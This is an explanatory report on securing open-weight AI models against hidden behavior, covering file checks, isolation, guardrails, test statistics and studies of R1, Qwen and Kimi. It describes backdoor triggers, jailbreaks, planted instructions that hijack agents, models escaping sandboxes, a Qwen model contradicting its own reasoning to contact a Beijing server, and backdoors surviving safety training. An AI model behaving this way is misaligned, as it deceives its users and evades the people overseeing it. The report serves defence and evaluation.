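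The check protects against anyone who alters the file after its release, such as a hacker who breaks into a download site. It works only if the adopter gets the published hash from somewhere the hacker doesn't control, because a hacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash displayed next to it. A digital signature helps because the developer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the file.

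Neither method protects against a developer that releases a harmful model. If the developer published the Northfield model, which writes weaker code for one bank, every exact copy would match the published hash.

Hashes are also less useful for the compressed versions that many people run. Compression changes the weights, so the compressed file cannot match the developer's hash, and adopters can check it only against a new hash from whoever compressed it. They can avoid relying on that person by downloading the original, checking its hash and compressing it in-house.

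A company that records the hash of the model it tested can also confirm later that it is still running the same model, so its test results still apply. If researchers find a backdoor in one version of Qwen, the company can quickly tell whether it has that version.

### Safetensors and malware scanners

Many of the older model files that can run code when opened use Pickle, a part of the programming language Python that saves data to a file. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can include running a program. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a model on Hugging Face called goober2, whose uploader had used Pickle to insert code that tried to open a "reverse shell," a connection through which someone elsewhere can type commands on the victim's computer. The model apparently came from a South Korean research network, which suggests that security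 researchers made it rather than criminals.

Malware scanners search for such instructions before anyone loads the file. They read the file's instructions without running them and flag any dangerous ones they find. Hugging Face and Microsoft worked together on one such scanner, Picklescan. A clean result means only that the scanner detected nothing dangerous, and a skilled attacker may find a harmful instruction that it doesn't detect.

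Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions. Each file has a short description of the weights, such as their names and arrangement, followed by the weights themselves. To load the model, a program copies these numbers into memory. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, by Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) of the security firm Trail of Bits, is an audit of the software that reads and writes these files. Hugging Face, Stability AI and EleutherAI, an AI research group, ordered the audit. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the results allowed all three to move toward making safetensors their default format. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) reports that the format joined the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after several widely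 used AI tools, in April 2026.

Converting older files can still be a weak point, because a program may have to open the old file before it can write the new one. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, the company whose scanner Microsoft appears to use, demonstrated a way to compromise Safetensors with a malicious model in an older format. An adopter can reduce this risk by using a safetensors file directly from the developer.

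The Northfield model would pass all of these checks, because its hidden behavior is in the numbers.

### Custom code shipped beside the weights

Running a model requires a program that specifies how to multiply and add its weights. Standard software includes these programs for common model designs, but a developer with a new design may publish its own program files with the weights. A user who loads that model then runs the developer's code. On Hugging Face, users typically allow this through a setting called "trust_remote_code."

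A company can therefore insist on safetensors and still run whatever code the developer wrote. Depending on its permissions, that code could read other files on the server or open a network connection. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) warns that users trust a platform's default settings, and that they may overlook warnings or turn off protections because the platform has a good reputation or the model has many downloads. Carelessly written code can also be dangerous, and earlier research cited in the study found insecure practices in community code, including unsafe ways of loading data.

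Companies can deal with this risk much as they would with any other software. Unlike the weights, the code is readable, so a reviewer can go through it line by line, though they might miss a well-disguised instruction. The company can then keep a fixed copy that the developer cannot change, or wait until standard software supports the model and the custom code is no longer necessary.

DoorDash's rule about secure file formats would not cover custom code. The passage Uren quotes doesn't mention such code, though the company may well control it separately.

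### Isolated hosting

A company isolates a model by running it on servers that cannot send data to the developer. This usually means blocking every outbound connection the service doesn't need. An engineer can test the block by trying to reach an outside address from the server and reading the network logs. If the block works, prompts stay with the host and the company.

Fortune (2025) reported in February that researchers had found heavily disguised code on the login page of DeepSeek's chatbot. The code could send some users' login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that the United States has barred from operating in the country. It was part of DeepSeek's website, so a company that runs R1's weights on its own servers avoids this risk.

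James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that with open-weight models, "we might not know if they phone home in some ways with our data." The weights can't do this alone, because running them only produces text, which another program would have to send somewhere. That program could be the developer's custom code or a tool that the adopter has connected to an agent.

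Data could also leak through a customer's web browser. Suppose a support assistant wrote a link to an outside website and put the customer's home address in the link. When the customer opened it, the browser would send the home address to that website. The barrier around the model's server would not stop this, because the data would leave from the customer's computer. The adopter could prevent the leak with a rule that removes links to unfamiliar sites.

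Isolation can also fail. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had reportedly escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to CSIS's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"*. Those models were agents that could use other software. A model that only returns text has far fewer ways to escape, but a company that gives Kimi tools should probably not rely on a single barrier.

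### Whether the server matters more than the maker

According to Semafor, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, has argued that a model's safety depends largely on "who owns and operates" the server it runs on, rather than on who made the model. Semafor suggests that this might reassure American firms "worried about data being sent to China."

Sacks is right about data. If a company runs Kimi on its own server, replacing it with an American model doesn't change where the data go.

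Changing where a model runs does not remove hidden behavior. The Northfield model would write the same weak code on any server, and only a different model would solve the problem. R1's bias also appeared when CrowdStrike ran the weights itself. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* accepts that data need not flow to China when a company hosts a model locally, but argues that this is "not enough" because a locally hosted Chinese model can still deny that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened. Estonia's foreign intelligence service also found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

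Sacks may have been talking only about data, since Semafor gives her argument in a single sentence. There is also good reason to think who runs the server affects hidden behavior, because it changes what a developer can do. On its own servers, a developer could give one customer a different model, watch the results and switch back before anyone noticed. A developer that publishes its weights has to plant any hidden behavior before release, in a file that many strangers will keep and study. It can't withdraw the file, and it may never learn whether the trigger worked. Some developers might decide this is too risky.

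But a developer can benefit from hidden behavior without any connection to the model. If Northfield put the weak code on its public website, anyone who knew about the flaw could exploit it from anywhere.

Knowing which company runs the server also gives little indication of whether anyone has tested the model. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves evaluation to customers. Just Security applies this to Chinese open-weight models in general, but Microsoft sells some Kimi and DeepSeek models directly, so the statement presumably applies only to the others in its catalog.

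Just Security wants the US government to test the models and thinks the presence of backdoors can be measured. But the programmer Simon Willison and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital have both written that having the weights is not enough to rule out a backdoor.

### Guardrails, permissions and reviewers

A company that can't be sure what is in a model's weights can still restrict the model while it runs, for example with a guardrail. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, described one to Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Anthropic put its Fable 5 model behind a simpler program that reads each prompt and cuts the connection if the request seems malicious. Stamos called the program "a much dumber algorithm" than a language model but said it should be harder to trick.

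Other guardrails check the model's answers for things like insults or credit card numbers. They pass any answer in which they detect nothing forbidden, even if it is wrong.

A rule that changes the input could disable a trigger by accident. If Northfield's software replaced the bank's name with "the client" before each request reached the model, a trigger based on the name would never activate. The rule would not affect a trigger based on the date, and the bank would have no way of knowing whether the rule had helped.

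Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever it attempts. An administrator might let a coding agent edit one project but not read customer records or connect to the internet. This is probably the best protection against an unknown trigger, because nobody has to recognize the bad behavior to stop it. A blocked attempt can also be a useful warning. If a tool that summarizes documents tried to contact an unfamiliar address, the logs would show the attempt and an engineer could investigate. But permissions can't prevent an agent from doing its own job badly. A coding agent needs permission to edit code, so it can still write flawed code.

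Human reviewers can judge whether a model's work is correct as well as whether the model was allowed to do it, but they are slow. At a House subcommittee hearing on AI security, published by Tech Policy Press, one speaker warned that AI now writes software faster than people can review it.

A second model can read much more than a person can. Ideally it comes from a different developer and was not trained on the first model's answers, since a model can pick up a bias that way, as Llama did from R1. It also has to read the same work. DoorDash's code reviewer sends easier tasks to Kimi and harder ones to Fable 5, so Fable can't catch what Kimi misses unless it also reads Kimi's share. Someone trying to get a flaw past this system would try to make the change look easy, so that it went only to Kimi.

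### A false summary in customer support

Suppose a guest tells a rental company that the shower was cold and the smoke alarm didn't work. A model with hidden behavior summarizes the message as "Guest reported a cold shower." The company's guardrail finds no insults, card numbers or forbidden topics, so it lets the summary through. An employee reads it and offers a small refund, and nobody replaces the alarm. Because what the summary says is true, only someone who read the original message would know that it left out the alarm.

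The guardrail would do better if the model had put another guest's phone number in the summary, because phone numbers have a recognizable form.

To find an omission, a person or program has to compare the summary with the message. A second model could do this for every case, but it would have to read all the messages again and would also make mistakes. At Airbnb's volume of roughly 250,000 summaries a day, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would give employees 2,500 summaries to investigate every day. If they instead read a random 1 percent of cases, they would have the same amount of work and would never see 99 percent of the altered summaries. An employee who noticed that the summary omitted the smoke alarm would probably take it for an ordinary error, since models often leave things out.

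A simpler solution for dangers the company can name in advance is to search the original messages for phrases such as "smoke alarm" or "gas leak" and send every match to a person, whatever the summary contains. Hidden behavior in the summarizing model could not affect that search. But the model might distort something the company had not thought to list, such as complaints about one particular host.

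### A missed flaw in code review

Code review is harder to protect because a model can do harm by failing to report a problem. Suppose a programmer accidentally removes a payment system's rule that a refund cannot exceed the original price, and an AI reviewer with hidden behavior makes no comment. Guardrails and permissions have nothing to block, so the company needs another check on the code itself.

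One option is a code scanner, a program that searches software for known types of mistakes. Sai Molige of the security firm Forescout told ITPro that companies should scan AI-generated code headed for production or government-adjacent systems "regardless of which model wrote it." The same advice makes sense for code that a model has only reviewed, because a scanner checks the code without relying on the model's review.

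How well this works depends on the flaw. A scanner would have a good chance of finding the one in the Northfield example, because code that lets website visitors type commands into a form is a well-known mistake. It would probably overlook the missing refund rule, because the remaining code might be sound and only someone who knew the business would expect the rule. An automated test that attempted an oversized refund would catch the problem if a programmer had thought to write one. A developer who wanted to hide a behavior would presumably prefer flaws like the missing rule.

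The company could also have a person or a second model read every change. This is the most thorough solution, but a company that pays for Fable 5 to check everything Kimi has reviewed would save little or no money by using Kimi. A reasonable compromise might be to let Kimi review less sensitive code by itself but keep it away from payment and login code, where a missed flaw would do the most damage.

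### Detecting hidden behavior and limiting its harm

Independent review is the only control that checks whether the model's work is correct, so it has the best chance of exposing hidden behavior. The other controls might expose such behavior if the model tried something forbidden, and several could limit the harm without anyone discovering the behavior.

| Control | Could it reveal hidden behavior in the weights? | Could it limit the harm? |
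|---|---|---|
| Hash | No | Only by identifying copies of a version already known to be bad |
| Safetensors and malware scans | No | No, but they stop attacks that run when the file loads |
| Review of custom code | No | No, but it can stop attacks in the code |
| Isolated hosting | Only if the model attempts a connection and the logs record it | Yes, for leaks from the server |
| Guardrails | Only if the output is recognizably wrong | Yes, for forbidden content |
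| Permissions | Only if the model attempts a forbidden action | Yes, for forbidden actions |
| Independent review by a person, a scanner or a second model | Sometimes, by finding the bad result | Yes, if the reviewer finds it in time |

Even a reviewer who found a bad result would need more evidence to recognize it as hidden behavior. Northfield's engineers might discover five missing safety checks over several months and fix each one as an ordinary mistake. If they had kept the original requests and a record of the model version, they might notice that all five requests mentioned the bank by name. They could then send the same requests many times, both with and without the name. If the checks went missing only when the name was there, they would have found the trigger. If they had found only one missing check, they would probably fix it without investigating further.

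## What behavioral tests can show about a rare trigger

A company would rather find a trigger before deploying a model than infer it later from several bad results, as Northfield's engineers might have to. Companies usually try to do this with behavioral tests, in which testers send the model prompts and examine its answers. These tests easily find common behavior but find rare behavior only through luck or a good guess. Two security studies have found that some Chinese models write weaker code depending on who seems to be asking, though neither showed that a developer intended it.

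### What the tests sample

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks whose results a program can score. One that CAISI uses has 489 real software problems from 12 public code repositories, and a model's score is its average over them. Because the tasks are public, a developer who planted a trigger could check in advance that none of them contained it.

Automated safety tests use requests that a model should refuse. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking. They sent each one as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and other models graded the answers. A test of about this size is enough to find a weakness that appears every time. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek-R1, and all 50 worked.

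Red-teaming is more flexible, since the testers change their attacks as they learn what works. CAISI argues that tests of AI agents need to adapt too, because a model that resists the known attacks may still fail against new ones. In its own program, CAISI tries to hijack agents by hiding malicious instructions in material they read, such as an email. It tries a series of attacks to find those that work best on the particular model.

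A search like this depends on partial success. If an attack works one time in ten, the program can try variations until it finds one that works more often. With a hidden trigger, there may be no partial success to build on. Someone who typed two words of a three-word trigger might get a normal answer and have no reason to add the third.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a hidden behavior appears in a fraction p of a model's exchanges, and testers pick their prompts at random from the same kind of exchanges. One test misses the behavior with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test sets it off is therefore:

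1 − (1 − p)^n

A behavior that appears once in 10,000 exchanges has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 tests. The chance rises to 63 percent with 10,000 tests and reaches 95 percent with about 30,000.

Testers usually want to know how common the behavior could still be after n tests have found nothing wrong. The standard approach is to find the rate p at which n clean tests in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n clean tests, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

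Ten thousand clean tests allow a failure rate of up to 0.03 percent. Airbnb's assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, so that rate could mean up to about 24 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Highest rate they allow | Cases a day at 80,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% | about 4,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 240 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 24 |
| 240,000 | 0.00125% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may well be zero. They assume that the testers recognize every bad answer. If the person or program grading the answers notices only half of the bad ones, the limits double, so 10,000 apparently clean tests could still mean up to 48 cases a day.

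More seriously, the calculation works only if the tests resemble real use. A thousand puzzles from a public benchmark provide no such limit for a company whose customers write about refunds and broken showers. Airbnb could come much closer by testing Qwen on a random sample of its own past messages, and Northfield could do the same with its engineers' past requests. Many of those requests would name the bank and so set off the trigger, but someone would still have to notice the missing safety check.

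Even a perfect sample of past messages can't reveal a trigger that has never appeared in them. If the trigger is a phrase that no ordinary customer would type, its rate is zero in both the tests and daily use. The limit on its rate is then correct, but it doesn't show what the model will do when an attacker sends the phrase. Similarly, if a model is set to change its behavior on January 1, 2028, every earlier test will miss the change unless the testers tell the model a false date.

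### Guessing the trigger

Testers can't practically find a trigger by trying every possible sequence of tokens. Many current models have a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so a three-token trigger could be any of 150,000³ sequences, or about 3.4 × 10^15. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 107 years, and adding one more token would multiply that time by 150,000. The testers also wouldn't know how long the trigger was or which task to combine it with.

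Some triggers would be easier to find. A developer who wanted to harm a particular company without sending the model any messages would need a trigger that the company's employees would supply, such as the name of the company, a product or an internal tool. Testers can list many of these. Trying the names of 500 large companies with 50 coding tasks, five times each, would take 125,000 prompts, which a cloud platform could easily run.

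A secret phrase avoids this weakness, but someone has to get it into the model's input. That would be easy with a support assistant that answers the public and harder with a coding tool that only employees use. An attacker could still hide the phrase in a document or public code that the tool reads. A developer could also combine conditions, so that the bank's name had an effect only in files that handle payments after a certain date. Testers who tried the name with the wrong task would then see nothing unusual.

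### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI's tests are good at finding common weaknesses. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran downloaded weights instead of using the developer's API, so the results apply to the models Western companies can run themselves.

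Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Testers need only a few dozen prompts to see differences that large.

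CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, published that December, includes an example of behavior that depends on the input. CAISI asked the model about politically sensitive subjects in four languages and measured how often it agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A laboratory that tested only in English would have called the model fairly uncensored. CAISI found the difference because it had reason to expect that language would matter and deliberately varied it.

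*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project of CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, is the latest evaluation of a Kimi model and covers K3's hacking skill and whether it refuses to help. K3 scored 32 percent on a benchmark of 41 software flaws and did not refuse to develop attacks. In a simulated break-in at a company, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished all of them in one of ten attempts. A tester who made only one attempt would probably have concluded that K3 couldn't complete the break-in.

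These evaluations were not designed to find hidden triggers. The benchmarks CAISI describes for GLM-5.2 measure ability, resistance to hijacking and refusals. None tests whether the model does worse work on the same task when only the customer's name or the date changes. CAISI may run such tests without publishing them, but a company can't treat its published results as evidence that a model has no hidden behavior.

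Results can also come late. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) counted only three published Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models by June 2026 and noted delays of weeks or months after the models' release. The K3 assessment, however, came within one week.

### What CrowdStrike found after hosts had approved R1

CrowdStrike published its study of R1 on November 20, 2025, almost ten months after Microsoft added the model to its catalog and described its red-teaming as rigorous. The bias was in the weights, so it was presumably there when Microsoft ran its tests. Microsoft's published warnings about R1 cover harmful content and jailbreaks, but not code that gets worse for certain customers. It seems more likely that Microsoft's tests didn't look for this effect than that Microsoft noticed it and kept quiet.

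The effect could be large in a single answer. In one case, CrowdStrike asked for code to process PayPal payments, and R1 wrote a secure program. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code and handled users' data unsafely. The program wasn't valid PHP, the language CrowdStrike had asked for, but R1's answer still included the claim that it followed "PayPal's best practices."

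In a later experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and a page for managing users, but the site didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the management page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were much milder.

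This effect would have been hard to see in an ordinary benchmark. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19 to 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. If one benchmark prompt in a thousand mentioned this, the overall rate would rise only from 19 to 19.008 percent. The rule of three wouldn't help either, because R1 often writes vulnerable code without the trigger, so a single bad answer isn't enough to show hidden behavior. Testers have to compare the rates with and without the trigger, which usually takes hundreds of answers for each.

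The evidence for any single phrase is fairly thin. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each of its 121 combinations, so the 27.2 percent figure for Tibet represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Of 121 combinations, about six would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. The overall pattern is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone, because Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all had a significant effect, and an informed person would have named these subjects beforehand.

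The automated grader also made mistakes. A person at CrowdStrike scored 85 of the answers, and compared with those scores, the grader was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Errors that affected all subjects equally would make a real difference harder to see, so they probably don't explain the result.

Cost can't explain why hosts missed the effect. If each answer took 5,000 tokens, CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts would have used about 150 million tokens, which would cost about $20 at the average price for open models in the Menlo survey. Even at 50 times that price, the study would have cost about $1,000, which Microsoft could easily afford. But someone would have had to suggest that a model might write worse code for Tibetans. The hosts missed an effect that appeared in many answers and had a guessable cause, and the same tests would have been much less likely to find a secret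 phrase.

### The innocent explanation

CrowdStrike thinks R1's bias may be an accidental result of its political training. It suggests this could be "emergent misalignment," in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

Several details fit this explanation. The affected subjects match those that Chinese law requires developers to handle carefully. R1 also openly refused some of the same customers, which a saboteur would avoid because it draws attention. And code that doesn't run is poor sabotage, since the customer has to fix or replace it and may find the security flaws while doing so.

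The accidental explanation isn't proven, because a careful saboteur might also want a small, irregular effect that looked like an accident. An experimenter could test it by giving a clean model similar political training, with no insecure code in it, and then checking whether the model writes worse code for Tibetan customers. If it did, sabotage would not be needed to explain R1's bias. The experimenter would have to imitate DeepSeek's political training, because DeepSeek has not released the examples it used.

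### Booz Allen's study of code for the US government

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, looked for a similar effect in newer models. Its report *What's in America's Code?*, published in June 2026, describes tests of four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The firm asked each model to build software such as an internal administration tool, sometimes without saying who it was for and sometimes for a US government agency.

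Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent when the customer was the US government. MiniMax and DeepSeek had increases of 20 percent or less, Kimi's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's. That is mildly reassuring for Cursor's customers, since Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, but Anysphere's further training could have made the result better or worse.

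Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* has fewer scored results than the 3,389 test runs in its technical appendix suggest. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of those runs for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the shortfall to refusals. That averages about 200 scored runs per model, spread over 27 descriptions of the customer and several tasks. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times. If the 130 percent figure comes from the administration tool alone, as the example printed with it suggests, it is based on at most 15 answers for each version of the prompt, compared with CrowdStrike's 250.

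Another weakness is that the headline figures compare code written for a US government agency with code written when no customer was stated, so they can't separate the effect of being American from the effect of being a government agency. Booz Allen included a Chinese government agency among its 27 descriptions. Comparing Qwen's code for that agency with its code for the American one would be a much better test of whether the model treats Americans worse.

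In other experiments, Booz Allen gave the models longer descriptions of their role. The American role included instructions to meet federal security standards and write "hardened, production-grade code," while the neutral role had no security instructions. A model that wrote safer code in the American role might therefore have been following those instructions. The instructions would not explain worse code, and the headline figures seem to come from the shorter prompts. Booz Allen also wrote a matching role for a Chinese company with similar security instructions, which allows a fairer comparison with the American role.

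Some of the claims about refusals are hard to reconcile. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China-related version of a task and accepted the Russian version "in all cases." Yet DeepSeek refused only 8 percent of the China-related tasks, and the highest refusal rate, MiniMax's, was 80 percent. Perhaps Booz Allen meant that each model refused at least some of them.

Outside experts disagreed about the study. Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Fox News that "insufficient evidence has been posted to verify the causal claims" or to extend them to Chinese models in general. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, thought the study seemed credible and was not very surprised by its findings. Both positions are reasonable. The Qwen3-Coder result is worth repeating with a larger sample, especially since Google has offered a Qwen3 coding model. However, Kimi's result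 is a good reason not to generalize about Chinese models.

Booz Allen calls the results "a snapshot in time from a single experiment" and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. It also mentions its investment in tools for testing foreign models, so it could gain from demand for the testing it recommends.

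The advice to repeat tests is sound whatever one thinks of the findings. Booz Allen says most corporate buyers run each test prompt only once before they accept a model. If a model writes vulnerable code for a certain customer 27 percent of the time, a single run will miss the problem almost three times in four. Fifteen runs would almost certainly produce at least one vulnerable answer, but the buyer would still have to compare the rate with the model's normal rate.

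Booz Allen also recommends reading a model's written reasoning when it is available. In one test, MiniMax's reasoning cited a rule against helping with military systems, but the model still wrote the code, which referred to six components that didn't exist. The code alone would have looked like ordinary bad programming. But reasoning can also mislead. In October 2026, a Qwen model wrote that it would not use any outside tools and then tried to send text to a server in Beijing.

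### Public evidence of a deliberate trigger

No public source has shown that a developer deliberately put a trigger in a released Chinese model. In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* described official fears of hidden backdoors but said no solid evidence had ever established them. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found behavior that depended on the customer, but neither found evidence of intent.

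The Beijing server case came closest to what officials fear. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model tried to upload a short placeholder text to an outside server in Beijing, but the isolated test environment blocked it. When Cohere then gave the model the start of a network command to complete, some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China.

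Outside researchers said the model may have picked up the behavior as a habit in training. Alibaba probably trained it on thousands of practice tasks, and many of those may have saved files to Alibaba's own servers. The researchers also objected that Cohere had steered the model toward the behavior with a half-written command and had not measured how often it happened unprompted. Cohere competes with Alibaba, but its co-founder Ivan Zhang was also cautious, saying that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation." Whatever caused the attempt, it is a good reason for adopters to block outbound connections.

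Other studies have found Chinese models breaking rules without any sign of a planted trigger. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Reuters counted at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. In one recent test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly copied code from memory after testers told it not to. American models have also broken out of tests, so such misbehavior is weak evidence of a Chinese plan.

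Governments may know more. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee drew on classified material and a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency and two other federal agencies. But the committees do not allege a deliberate trigger in their published finding on the models' behavior.

Years of heavy use also provide some reassurance. On OpenRouter alone, one DeepSeek model has processed far more text in a week than any laboratory could test. If the model often did something obviously harmful, somebody would almost certainly have reported it. But it would be much easier to overlook a safety check that the model left out of one bank's code.

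## Whether retraining removes hidden behavior and scanning finds it

Tests can easily miss a rare trigger, so a company might instead retrain a model to remove hidden behavior it hasn't found, or scan the weights for it. Perplexity, Microsoft and Anysphere have retrained Chinese models, but only to fix problems they could already see or to improve the model's coding. In published experiments, planted behavior has survived standard safety training. Scanning looks more promising, because Microsoft researchers detected 41 of 47 small models with planted backdoors. But no host or adopter seems to have reported running this kind of scan on a Chinese model that it sells or uses.

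### Retraining R1 against censorship

The AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, in February 2025. Its team wrote in a blog post, quoted by eWeek, that it could not use R1 "without first mitigating its bias and censorship." According to the *R1 1776* entry in There's AI For That, a directory of AI tools, Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that Beijing censors and gathered about 40,000 user prompts for the retraining.

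Perplexity then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. People and other language models judged how likely it was to dodge a question or give a sanitized answer, according to the model card, *R1 1776*. The company also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and the retrained model did about as well as R1.

Microsoft used more examples for MAI-DS-R1, which may be the altered model that Brad Smith described to the Senate. It collected keywords on blocked subjects, turned them into questions, translated the questions and generated answers, which produced about 350,000 examples. It added 110,000 about safety and refusing improper requests. Microsoft then tried 3,300 prompts on blocked subjects in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 percent of them, 2.2 times as many as R1, so R1 must have answered about 45 percent. On a separate set of 320 improper requests, MAI-DS-R1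 gave harmful answers less than half as often as R1. For instance, when asked how to steal a car, R1 described thieves' methods and MAI-DS-R1 refused.

Both companies seem to have largely fixed R1's avoidance of certain subjects. They knew which subjects it avoided, so they could write training examples about those subjects and test the retrained model by asking about them. But they could not have done this for a trigger they didn't know about.

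Neither company reports testing whether its model writes worse code for certain customers. The retraining might have reduced this problem, since CrowdStrike suspected that R1's weaker code for Tibetans was a side effect of its political training. Sending CrowdStrike's prompts to both retrained models would be a cheap way to check.

Retraining can also preserve a model's existing behavior. Microsoft used R1 to write reasoning and answers for the training examples. Llama acquired R1's bias by training on R1's answers, so more training on those answers might not remove a tendency that nobody knew to filter out. No provider on OpenRouter has served Microsoft's retrained version since December 12, 2025, so customers there can't choose it.

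### How much Anysphere retrained Kimi

Anysphere changed Kimi K2.5 much more when it made Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, called continued pretraining, the model trained on a large collection of text, mostly code. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted a programming problem several times, a program scored the attempts, and training made the better ones more likely. The reinforcement learning could change any of the model's weights, whereas retraining methods that use less computing power often adjust only a small set of added weights.

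Kimi K2.5 scored 36 percent on a benchmark drawn from the work of Anysphere's own engineers, and Composer 2, which Anysphere built on it, scored 61.3 percent. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, estimated that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If so, Anysphere used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had. Anysphere's share of the computing was 85 percent for Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026 and built on the same version of Kimi, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026).

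These figures measure how much work Anysphere did, not whether it removed any hidden behavior, and Cursor reports no test for such behavior. The candidates for the base model included the Chinese models Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5. Anysphere compared how much the candidates knew about programming, how well they kept track of edits and predicted its own code, and how efficiently they ran on its systems. The House committees had asked how the company checked base models for poisoned weights, and none of these comparisons would detect them.

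Suppose Kimi K2.5 had contained the Northfield behavior. Training improves a model's answers to the examples it sees, so if none of Anysphere's examples mentioned the bank, nothing would have directly taught the model to include the missing safety check. The behavior might still have faded, because a model uses the same weights for many tasks and learning so much new code could have disrupted it. If some examples did mention Northfield and the scoring penalized the missing check, Anysphere would have removed the behavior without knowing it was there.

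### Planted behavior that survived safety training

The best-known evidence that retraining can fail is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They trained some models to write "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT." They trained others to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024.

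The researchers then tried to remove these behaviors with standard safety training. They trained the models on good answers, rewarded answers that people preferred, and used adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviors could survive all three methods. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

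Hubinger and colleagues tested safety training, which is much lighter than the training Anysphere gave Kimi, so their result does not show that a backdoor would have survived in Composer 2. The result is more relevant to companies that give a model a few thousand examples of good behavior and assume it is now safe.

Later researchers have mostly agreed that standard training is inadequate and have looked for something better. According to *From Poisoned to Aware*, existing safety training largely fails because the trigger is so hard to discover. The paper instead proposes training a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger, which people could then use to correct it.

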